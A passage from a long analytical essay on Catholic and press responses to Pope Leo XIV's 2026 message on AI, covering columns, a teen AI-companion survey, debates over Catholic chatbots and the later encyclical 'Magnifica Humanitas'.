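Soon after the message appeared, Father Thomas Dailey (2026) wrote about it in *AI is not our friend*, a column for the Catholic newspaper The Dialog. Dailey holds a chair in homiletics (the art of preaching) and social communications at Saint Charles Borromeo Seminary in the Archdiocese of Philadelphia. He belongs to the Oblates of St Francis de Sales, and Leo published the message on the feast of their patron saint.

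Dailey traces the pope's concern for the "proper order of things" to his background as an Augustinian friar, and finds in the message "two major disorders that AI has foisted upon us." St Augustine taught that people go wrong by loving good things in the wrong order, so on this reading AI does harm when it takes a place in someone's life that belongs to God or other people. Dailey's framework is plausible because Leo ends the message by asking that innovation be "oriented" towards communication, though he doesn't mention Augustine in it or call anything a disorder.

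The first disorder is reliance on AI as an all-knowing friend. Dailey's examples are people who use GPS on roads they already know, trust Grammarly to fix their writing, and turn automatically to Alexa and Siri. Most of these are milder than what Leo describes, since a driver who follows GPS to work may be losing his sense of direction but isn't treating the GPS as an all-knowing friend.

Dailey then quotes Leo on surrendering our imagination to machines, but leaves out the words about burying the talents we have been given. Wolens leaves out the same argument in PC Gamer, but the omission is more surprising from Dailey, who is a priest.

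The second disorder is the simulation of affection. The survey Dailey cites suggests that this was already happening, although he calls the challenge "more visionary", as if it lay mostly in the future.

He recommends personal responsibility and education. He tells his readers that they may not be developers or regulators, but they can cultivate "real" intelligence and learn to use AI purposefully. He leaves out cooperation, the second of Leo's three pillars, and what Leo asked of companies and lawmakers. This is understandable in a newspaper column for ordinary Catholics, who can't redesign chatbots, although they can influence lawmakers by voting.

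Dailey also calls the pope "no luddite", a reference to the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. He is right, since Leo wants to guide innovation, not stop it. Dailey explains this by saying the pope knows AI "is here to stay", but Leo never says that. He argues that people can still decide what AI becomes.

### The survey of teenagers and AI companions

Dailey writes that, according to "recent research", about a third of American teenagers find conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with friends. He doesn't name the source, but his wording matches *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, a 2025 press release from Common Sense Media, an American organization that advises families about media and technology.

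Robb and Mann (2025) give the full results in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. About two-thirds came from a panel NORC had recruited at random, and the rest from a commercial panel that people choose to join. The margin of error was 4.2 percentage points.

In one question, the teenagers compared conversations with AI companions to conversations with real-life friends. Only 10% found the AI conversations more satisfying, 21% found them about the same, and 67% found them less satisfying, with most of these choosing "much less". Dailey's "one-third" is therefore accurate, but most of that third found the two about the same.

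He is also right that the figure describes teenagers in general, not only those who use AI companions. This is a weakness in the survey, because 28% of the respondents had never used one. Only 2% skipped the question, so about a quarter of the sample compared their friends with something they had never tried. If all of them answered "less satisfying", the share of users who found AI companions at least as satisfying as friends would be about 43%. If some of them guessed more favourably, it would be lower. Robb and Mann don't give a separate figure for users.

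The definition of an AI companion was also broad. It covered Character.AI and Replika, as well as ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them as companions. Robb and Mann warn that some respondents may have counted ordinary uses such as homework help.

Other answers in the survey are less alarming than the one Dailey chose. Of the teenagers, 46% saw AI companions as a tool or program, and only 9% saw them as a friend or best friend. Among users, 80% spent more time with their friends than with AI companions, and 6% spent less.

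The best support for Dailey's worry is that a third of teenage users had discussed something important or serious with an AI companion instead of a real person, though about half of them had done so only once or twice. This is better evidence of AI taking another person's place than a comparison of how satisfying the conversations were, because teenagers were reporting what they had done.

### Dailey's second column

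In May, shortly before a symposium on AI at his seminary, Dailey's *Spiritual consciousness in a world of ‘genuine’ AI* returned to Leo's request that innovation be oriented towards communication. Dailey asked whether innovation had taken that direction since January. The gains in efficiency suggest to him that it has, but he worries about what AI does to us and what it might do without us.

Dailey's first worry repeats one from his January column, with a new example. The biologist Richard Dawkins, author of *The God Delusion*, had said it would be "extremely hard not to treat" chatbots "as genuine friends". Dailey sees this as an example of how AI blinds people to the difference between "a who and a what".

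The second worry goes beyond the message. Dailey writes about companies racing to build an AI that thinks for itself, a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US military, and a documentary about whether AI could be conscious. In January Leo wrote about what people and companies do with AI, and he did not discuss machines that escape human control.

Dailey then discusses alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. He describes one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly. He objects that researchers and developers don't address what AI should be aligned *to*. He answers that only an experience of the Holy Spirit can direct human intelligence towards the fulfilment of life.

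The objection is partly fair, because a method for training a model on people's preferences doesn't show that those preferences are good. But the field does address the question. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents on the values and conduct they want from their models, and researchers have argued for years about whose values an AI should follow. Dailey could have argued that their answers are wrong or leave out God.

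Dailey doesn't really answer the question he started with. In January, Leo made specific requests, including labels on AI content, transparency from developers and AI literacy in schools. Dailey could have checked whether anyone had acted on them, but he gives no examples. He does now list all three of Leo's pillars, including cooperation, which he left out in January.

### Worship, physical presence and truthful reporting

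On 26 January, Bill Schmitt (2026), in *World Communications Day Message Outlines AI's Risks for Humans*, presented the message as a "checklist of concerns", beginning with Leo's theology. Some other commentators thought the main point was how people use AI in daily life. Schmitt used the National Catholic Register's translation.

Terry Mattingly, an American religion columnist who is Eastern Orthodox, was more interested in worship. His Religion Unplugged column, *Pope Leo Tackles Bots, Belief And Faith In The Digital Age*, discusses the message alongside Moltbook, an online platform that opened in late January for AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks on their own. People could read the posts but not join in. The agents soon produced a "Church of Molt", whose doctrines included "Memory is sacred" and "The pulse is prayer" (the pulse is a regular system check).

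Mattingly takes these doctrines from Grok, the chatbot on the social media platform X. This is an odd choice in a column about a message that tells people to check AI output against outside sources. It is also unclear how much of the religion the agents invented themselves, since people set them up and can tell them what to write.

Mattingly also suggests that people treat their devices as objects of devotion, bending over their phones as if in prayer. Leo doesn't discuss worship of technology, although his word "oracle" has a religious sense. Mattingly ends with a warning from the *Harry Potter* novels against trusting anything that thinks for itself if you can't see where it keeps its brain. A father says this to his daughter after she has confided in an enchanted diary that writes back. The diary is a good comparison for Leo's "hidden architects of our emotional states", and the warning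 also fits Leo's complaint about opaque algorithms.

Sister Hosea Rupprecht (2026), associate director of the Pauline Center for Media Studies, emphasized physical presence. She had been learning American Sign Language vocabulary from an app, but the "clumsy, nerve-wracking but rewarding" experience of signing with other people reminded her that communication is "an embodied act". Her example also fills a gap in the message. Leo writes a great deal about voices, but people who sign can communicate without one, though they rely heavily on the face.

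In her best story, an AI platform she was using to draft a prayer service told her it would pray for her, and she briefly felt "warm and fuzzy" before laughing at the idea. Her reaction shows that the kind of simulated feeling Leo describes can momentarily move even someone who knows better. The Catholic Register, a Canadian newspaper, ran her article as a guest editorial after reporting on a chatbot called "AI Jesus".

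Rupprecht is less reliable on the details of the text. She writes that the pope asks people to design algorithms that seek the truth, but he asks media companies not to let algorithms override their duty to seek it. She also shortens his sentence on "painful consequences" to say that society suffers them, while Leo wrote that individuals suffer them and that society is damaged as well. She advises readers to make things without technology, spend time with people (she recommends "date night") and learn how algorithms work.

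Father Cedric Prakash (2026), a Jesuit and human rights activist in India, draws a political lesson from the message. He asks how many of the country's Catholic communicators have written about the revision of its voter rolls, which he says is disenfranchising millions of legitimate citizens. He also asks who has taken a stand on the treatment of minorities, adivasis (indigenous peoples) and dalits (people at the bottom of the caste system). He argues that AI offers an easy view of such matters but may mainly serve those who want to control people's lives. He wants communicators to work at the grassroots instead.

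Leo mentions none of these Indian issues, but his message supports Prakash better than Prakash shows. Leo connects disinformation with the crisis in field reporting and calls information "a public good", but Prakash quotes neither passage. Prakash also makes one mistake about the text when he says that Leo blames AI for increasing social polarization. Leo blames social media algorithms, and then says that uncritical reliance on AI makes matters worse.

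### Should Catholics talk to chatbots at all?

Marc Barnes, who edits the American Catholic magazine New Polity, and Reuben Slife went through the message line by line in the magazine's podcast episode *Pope Leo XIV on AI Chatbots*. The episode description highlights Leo's claim that AI encroaches on human relationships and his wish to overcome the "anthropomorphizing tendencies of AI systems". In the message, Leo expects AI literacy to help overcome these tendencies by teaching people to treat the systems as tools.

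In New Polity's *AI Chatbots Are Evil*, Barnes argues that the natural purpose of conversation is communion with another intelligence. Because a chatbot has no intelligence, he says, anyone who converses with one defeats that purpose. Knowing that it is a machine doesn't help, in his view, because to converse with something is already to treat it as intelligent. He accepts that people can use a chatbot as a search engine, but thinks they will be tempted to chat because its makers built it for that.

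Barnes's view is much stricter than the message. Leo grants that chatbots imitating feelings can be entertaining, and he objects to those that companies have made *excessively* affectionate, which implies that some warmth would be acceptable. Barnes thinks having an AI girlfriend is wrong from the first conversation.

Barnes's argument depends on the claim that every conversation aims at communion. But people also rehearse difficult talks in an empty room, and few would call that a sin. Barnes could answer that a chatbot, unlike an empty room, gives the pretence of replying. The problem would then be the pretence, which better design could reduce. That position is closer to Leo's. New Polity also published a rebuttal, *In Defense of AI Chatbots*.

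Barnes applied his view to the Church in New Polity's *Delete Magisterium AI*, which he wrote after Christmas 2025, a few weeks before the message. Magisterium AI is a chatbot that uses Catholic documents to answer questions about the faith. Matthew Harvey Sanders, who runs Longbeard, the company that makes it, had defended it in a London lecture that December. He called it a tool and "not an oracle", because it cites its sources and sends people back to them. Sanders (2025) had argued in *In Defense of Catholic AI*, an earlier reply to another Catholic critic, that giving up such projects would leave a mission field to "relativist technologies".

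Barnes has three main objections apart from his general one:

- **Probability.** A language model picks its words by probability, so even its correct answers about the faith are only probably correct. This is the weakest objection. Developers can set a model to choose the likeliest word every time, which removes most of the chance, and human teachers make mistakes too.
- **Witness.** Christians hand on the faith as something they believe and answer for, but nobody stands behind what the chatbot produces. When it wished Barnes peace, "no one" was wishing him anything. This is close to Leo's complaint about "unthought thoughts".
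- **Results.** Catholics have made their own versions of radio, television and websites, and the Church in the West has shrunk anyway. Barnes concedes that these efforts may have slowed the decline, so the comparison doesn't show that they failed.

The two men also disagreed about what the pope wanted. Sanders treated Leo's November letter to the Builders AI Forum as "marching orders", quoting the pope's statement that innovation can be "a form of participation in the divine act of creation". Barnes replied that this might be true of many inventions but not of chatbots.

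Leo's January message doesn't mention Catholic chatbots, so it did not settle the matter. Sanders can point to its advice to treat AI systems as tools and check their sources, which Magisterium AI's citations make easier. But the chatbot also greets users with a friendly "Good morning!", and Barnes can cite the message's warning about simulated relationships. They still disagreed in a later podcast, New Polity's *Debate*, where Sanders argued that the Vatican was open to creating a true artificial intelligence. New Polity has since begun promoting an "anti-chatbot alliance", with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

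### Little criticism of the message itself

Catholic criticism of the January message itself is hard to find in English. Barnes attacks Catholic chatbots, not the pope, and Prakash criticizes Catholic communicators. This may be partly because a World Communications Day message has little authority and this one makes few detailed proposals, so Catholics who disagreed had little need to say so.

Dailey, Mattingly, Rupprecht and Prakash don't mention Leo's call for regulation to keep people from becoming attached to chatbots, so none of them raises the most obvious objection, which is that he is vague about how it would work. A month after Leo made that call, Luke Collins (2026) predicted in *The Pope is asking the right questions about AI*, an approving article in the Catholic Herald, that Leo's response would not be "to draw lines around technology" but to insist that no machine can replace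 conscience.

The charge that the Church's use of AI is inconsistent with the pope's warnings came from a secular outlet and concerned his February advice to priests on homilies. In *Artificial Indulgence* (2026), Futurism wrote that this advice sat "awkwardly" with a Vatican plan to use AI to translate liturgical texts into up to 60 languages in real time. The Vatican had announced the plan on the day Leo met the priests.

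AI translation is defensible because a translated text still has a human author, and Leo accepts in the January message that AI can help with communication tasks. The Vatican's own AI rules also require that technology "never overtake or replace human beings", according to Axios' *The pope moves to police AI* (2026). The defence would be weaker if priests came to rely on AI translation to speak to parishioners whose language they could have learned.

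The encyclical in May drew sharper criticism. *‘The Grand Humbling’*, in Letters from Leo, names Raymond Arroyo, a well-known American Catholic broadcaster, among those who attacked the encyclical.

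## From World Communications Day to the encyclical: how the message was reread

Leo returned to the themes of his message several times that spring, changing the emphasis. In March he wrote about children who treat chatbots as friends. On World Communications Day, he didn't mention chatbots. A week later he presented his encyclical in a speech about power, exclusion and weapons.

### Children and chatbots

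The March text was a letter to Marco Girardo, the director of Avvenire, for the anniversary of its children's supplement, Popotus. The letter came out on 22 March, according to Aleteia's *Pope to parents* (2026). Cardiel reported that Leo wrote that children must not come to believe chatbots can be "their best friends or the oracle of all knowledge". He feared this would dull their intelligence and capacity for relationships.

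That sentence joins two worries that are separate in the January message. The "oracle" comes from the part on thinking, and the harm to relationships comes from the part on simulation. The letter is also more specific about who is at risk. In January, Leo wrote of "the most vulnerable" and mentioned children only once, when he asked the heads of online platforms to care for the common good as they do for their own children.

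Leo had spoken about protecting children before the January message. At the November 2025 conference on the dignity of children in the age of AI, he said that governments should "design and implement policies that protect the dignity of minors", according to USCCB's *Pope calls for greater vigilance over children's access to AI* (2025). He suggested updating data protection laws, which is more concrete than anything he asked of lawmakers in January. In the January message, he added that regulation could prevent emotional attachment, and he didn't limit this protection to minors.

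Aleteia's headline was "Pope to parents: Don't let kids think chatbots are friends". Leo was writing to a newspaper editor, and his "we" is not limited to parents. Still, the headline is much closer to the text than the January headlines about girlfriends were, because Leo himself was writing about friendship.

### 17 May and the new Vatican commission

After the midday prayer in St Peter's Square, Leo spoke only two sentences about World Communications Day, printed in *The Pope’s words at the Regina Cæli prayer* (Leo XIV, 2026). He named the theme, then encouraged everyone to promote communication that respects "the truth of the human person", on which all innovation should focus. This resembles the end of the January message, where he wanted innovation oriented towards communication. He then turned to a week of events about the environment. These remarks alone gave reporters no reason to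 write about chatbots, regulation or the "handful of companies".

The day before, the Vatican had published a decree setting up a commission on AI. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who signed it, heads the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, the Vatican department for social questions. According to Czerny (2026), in *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi*, Leo approved the commission on 3 May. Seven Vatican bodies, including the Dicastery for Communication, each appoint a representative, and Czerny's department coordinates the work for the first year. The commission helps these bodies share information about their AI projects and about policies for using AI inside the Holy See, but it has no power over companies.

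The decree establishing the commission doesn't mention the January message, so the timing alone doesn't show that one led to the other. The decree's stated reasons are the rapid spread of AI, its possible effects on humanity and the Church's concern for human dignity. The commission first met on 17 June. *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026), from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, reports that members recalled two earlier texts, the Rome Call for AI Ethics (a 2020 pledge that Microsoft and IBM signed) and the papal message on AI and peace for 2024. Czerny also spoke of the strong response to the encyclical. The account doesn't mention the January message, although the department responsible for World Communications Day was represented at the meeting.

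### The pope rereads his own message

The conference on 21 May has a much clearer link to the message because it took the message's title. De Carvalho reported for Vatican News that the Dicastery for Communication brought academics, technology experts and journalists to the Pontifical Urbaniana University in Rome to discuss what AI does to individuals, communities and nations. *An African perspective on AI* (2026), an article in the Nigerian newspaper National Record, reports that participants warned about deepfakes, disinformation, biased algorithms and people excluded from digital life. The January message discusses all four subjects, as well as affectionate chatbots, which the newspaper does not list.

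Leo brought up chatbots himself when he received the participants the next day. In January he had written that "technology that exploits our need for relationships" can do harm. In May, in a sentence that cited the January message, he named the technology and described the harm as something that had already happened: "the damage caused when chatbots and other technologies exploit our need for human relationships". Chatbots were the only product he mentioned when he summarized his own text, which is good evidence that CNN had not exaggerated a minor remark in January.

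But Leo also made the message more religious. The January text treated AI literacy as a set of practical skills, whereas in May he said that digital literacy "must also include an education in the truth about God". He cited both the message and the council's decree *Inter Mirifica* for the hope that technologies might "contribute to the salvation of those who use them", though the message doesn't mention salvation and that idea comes from the decree. A secular school could adopt nearly all of the January programme unchanged, which is harder to say of the May version.

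Leo ended the speech by hoping for "a restored trust in technology", which he described as a product of human genius. The Vatican's own media took their headline from this line, "Church must restore ‘trust in technology,’ guide people to Christ" (Watkins, 2026). The headline turns his hope into a duty. It also leaves out the damage done by chatbots and so, as in January, is milder than the pope's own words.

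In the same speech, Leo said he hoped the encyclical would "contribute to answering" the anthropological challenge he had described in the January message, so he saw the two documents as parts of one effort. But the message did not necessarily lead to the encyclical. He signed the encyclical less than sixteen weeks after the message came out, and work on so long a text had probably begun by January. Both may come from the concern with AI that he had expressed since his election.

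### What the encyclical shares with the message

*Magnifica Humanitas* has roughly 42,300 words, according to Fauria, about twenty times as many as the message. Leo signed the encyclical on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and the Vatican released it ten days later. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) lists the encyclical's main warnings, four of which have a counterpart in the January message.

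| Subject | January message | Encyclical |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Relying on AI erodes the ability to think, feel and communicate | Instant answers weaken creativity, discernment and patience (Axios) |
| Simulated relationships | Chatbots imitate feelings and so simulate a relationship | AI simulates care, and vulnerable users take it for real connection (Axios) |
| Truth | AI fabricates "parallel realities", and too few reporters check facts on the spot | Disinformation and the blurring of fact and fiction destabilize democracy (Axios) |
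| Power | A handful of companies can steer behaviour and rewrite history | A few actors hold the data, computing power and regulatory influence (Axios) |
| War | Not mentioned | "No algorithm can make war morally acceptable" (quoted by Axios) |

The row on simulated relationships changes least. The row on power changes more, because in January Leo worried about companies that influence what people believe, and in the encyclical he also worries about inequality. The encyclical also mentions regulatory influence, which complicates his January request that lawmakers protect people from chatbots. Lawmakers will find that harder to do if the companies that make the chatbots have a large say in the rules.

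His treatment of bias has also shifted from how AI distorts people's view of the world to how it is used to make decisions about them. The January message describes AI models that pass on "an altered perception of reality" and so prolong existing injustices. According to Axios, the encyclical focuses especially on systems that decide who gets a job, credit or public services. AI literacy, his main remedy in January, does little for people who lose a job offer because of an algorithm they never see, which can happen even if they avoid chatbots completely.

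Employment is the clearest example of a subject that the encyclical expanded. In January Leo discussed the prospects of only two groups of workers, artists and journalists. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* lists labour among the encyclical's main subjects. At the presentation, the theologian Leocadie Lushombo pointed to the encyclical's criticism of the mining that supplies minerals for AI hardware and data centres. That topic would have been out of place in a message about communication but fits a successor to *Rerum Novarum*.

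The encyclical also bears on the disagreement between the novelist Javier Cercas and Bishop Pompili over whether technology is neutral. Leo writes that it never is, because the people who "devise, finance, regulate, and use it" leave their mark on it, as quoted in Vatican News' *Pope Leo’s ‘Magnifica humanitas’*. This goes further than Cercas's example of the printing press, in which only the printer makes a choice, because it includes the designers and investors involved before anyone uses the tool. The warning about instant answers and lost patience supports Pompili's stronger claim that tools shape their users. Czerny stayed closer to Cercas when he presented the encyclical. He said that AI's direction is "not written into the technology itself" but depends on our choices, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed*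 (2026).

### "Disarming" AI

Leo presented the encyclical in person on 25 May, and his most quoted line was that AI "needs to be disarmed". In *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) explained that people should free AI "from logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". This applies to autonomous weapons that hardly anyone can control, about which he had heard "very troubling voices", and to algorithms that block people's access to healthcare, employment and security.

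The word is harsher than Leo's language in January, when he said the task was to guide innovation, not stop it, but the policy is much the same. His comparison with nuclear power suggests this, since nuclear disarmament gets rid of warheads and leaves power stations running. He said that AI, "like nuclear energy", must serve everyone, and he told his audience not to fear it.

Leo said he had deliberately used harsher language, choosing a strong word because the moment needed "words capable of attracting attention". Catholic News Service put that word, "disarm", in its headline, as did the Catholic Herald in *Pope Leo XIV unveils first encyclical with call to ‘disarm’ AI* (Colsy, 2026). Reporters covering the January message had to find their own angle, and some of the words they used ("girlfriends", "slop") were not in the text. Leo supplied the headline word in May, so the coverage was more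 uniform and easier to check against what he had said.

One report of the speech misstated its connection to the January message. Catholic News Service wrote that Leo anchored his address in the World Communications Day theme, said that AI is increasingly simulating "human voices and faces", and raised questions about "consciousness, responsibility, friendship and truth". The press office's text of the speech doesn't contain the phrase "human voices and faces" or mention the day, and neither does a second official copy, *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026). The January message does list consciousness, responsibility and friendship in that order, directly after its words about simulated voices and faces. The reporter most likely took the sentence from the message, perhaps as background, and mistakenly attributed it to the speech. Leo could have departed from his script, but the press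 office presents its text as the address he delivered.

Leo's January message warned about deepfakes and chatbots, and in it a voice was the mark of a particular person, which a machine could copy. He used the word differently on 25 May, in a speech about power. When he spoke of "the silence of those who have no voice when decisions are made", having a voice meant having a say in what happens.

### From chatbots to power and war

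Vatican News headlined the January message "Technology must serve the human person, not replace it". Its headline for the encyclical, "AI Must Serve Humanity Not Concentrate Power", kept the idea of service but changed the warning from replacing people to concentrating power. Axios began with the Tower of Babel, whose builders in the Bible wanted to reach heaven, as an image of an achievement that "concentrates power, weakens truth and turns people into data points". It gave one sentence to simulated care, the second of its five warnings.

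War had entered the coverage before the encyclical came out. KSAT's *Pope decries the rise of AI-directed warfare* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that Leo warned of a "spiral of annihilation" when he visited Sapienza University in Rome on 14 May, three days before World Communications Day. Fauria writes that in the encyclical Leo called the Church's "just war" doctrine, which allows force against an aggressor under strict conditions, "outdated". Some American conservatives, including Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic convert, had invoked that doctrine against the pope's criticism of policies such as the war in Iran.

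Christopher Olah's presence among the speakers on 25 May added to the political interest. He is a co-founder of Anthropic, an AI company that had clashed with the Trump administration because it refused certain military uses of its technology, as Álvarez Cuadrado (2026) noted in *Pope Leo presents Magnifica Humanitas*. Some critics objected to his presence, but it was consistent with the January message, in which Leo asked the technology industry to cooperate with everyone else. Olah told the audience that commercial and other incentives influence AI developers, and that they need "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing". This is an unusual request from a company founder, and it agrees with Leo's view that no sector can steer AI alone. Olah was responding to the encyclical and the invitation, and there is no sign that the January message prompted his remarks.

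Fauria's story was about enthusiasm among people who aren't religious. Saint Hoax, an Instagram account with more than three million followers, posted a video about the call to disarm AI with the caption "Love my woke pope (I'm not even Catholic)". An X user joked about "the atheism leaving my body". These individual posts can't show how common the feeling was, and the comedian whose video about the encyclical drew over three million views is Catholic. PC Gamer's writers and some atheists on Lemmy had greeted the January message in the same spirit, and the main change since then was that the audience had grown.

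Coverage of the encyclical still discussed chatbots, but as a secondary subject. Catholic News Service gave relationships more prominence than it had in January, when it mentioned affectionate chatbots late in its report. Its report on the encyclical mentions the weakening of human relationships in the first sentence. Dan Rober, a professor of Catholic studies, told Axios that the warnings about children and about people who use chatbots as therapists or substitute friends could appeal well beyond Catholic circles. But none of these outlets led with chatbots. Their headlines focused on power and war, and jobs, though important in the encyclical, mostly appeared further down.

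Reporters and scholars also continued to disagree about how much the pope was relying on regulation. Fauria described the encyclical as a call for "robust regulation", while the philosopher Mirela Oliva told Axios that its guidelines should develop "from the bottom up rather than top down". The January message is consistent with both views, since the pope asked for education as well as laws.

### Who used the message afterwards

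Church bodies continued to cite the message by name. *Are We Still Listening?*, an article from the Catholic Military Ordinariate of Australia, the diocese that serves the country's armed forces, combines the message with the pope's remarks of 17 May. It warns about tools that mimic faces and voices and calls for more digital literacy. Father Dailey also took the question for his May column from the message. The message certainly influenced these texts and the conference in Rome, because the writers and organizers named it as their source. All of them are Catholic, and they mostly took up the parts about human dignity and education.

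Influence on lawmakers is much harder to establish. On 21 August Leo spoke to the International Catholic Legislators Network, whose annual meeting was on "Human Dignity and Artificial Intelligence: Challenges, Chances and Control". In *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting* (Leo XIV, 2026), he called this "one of the defining questions of our age". The network's members are politicians who could act on his request for "appropriate regulation" of chatbots. But by August the encyclical had also appeared and there had been a great deal of news about AI, so their choice of theme does not prove that they were responding to the message.

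The same caution applies to any law on AI companions passed since January 2026. California and New York had legislated on companion chatbots in 2025, before the message was published, and the deaths that led Megan Garcia and other parents to sue had given politicians strong reasons to act that were independent of it. Crediting the message with a later law would require a reference to it in the bill, a committee report or a sponsor's speech. Even a sponsor who cited the pope might well mean the encyclical or his November appeal on behalf of minors.
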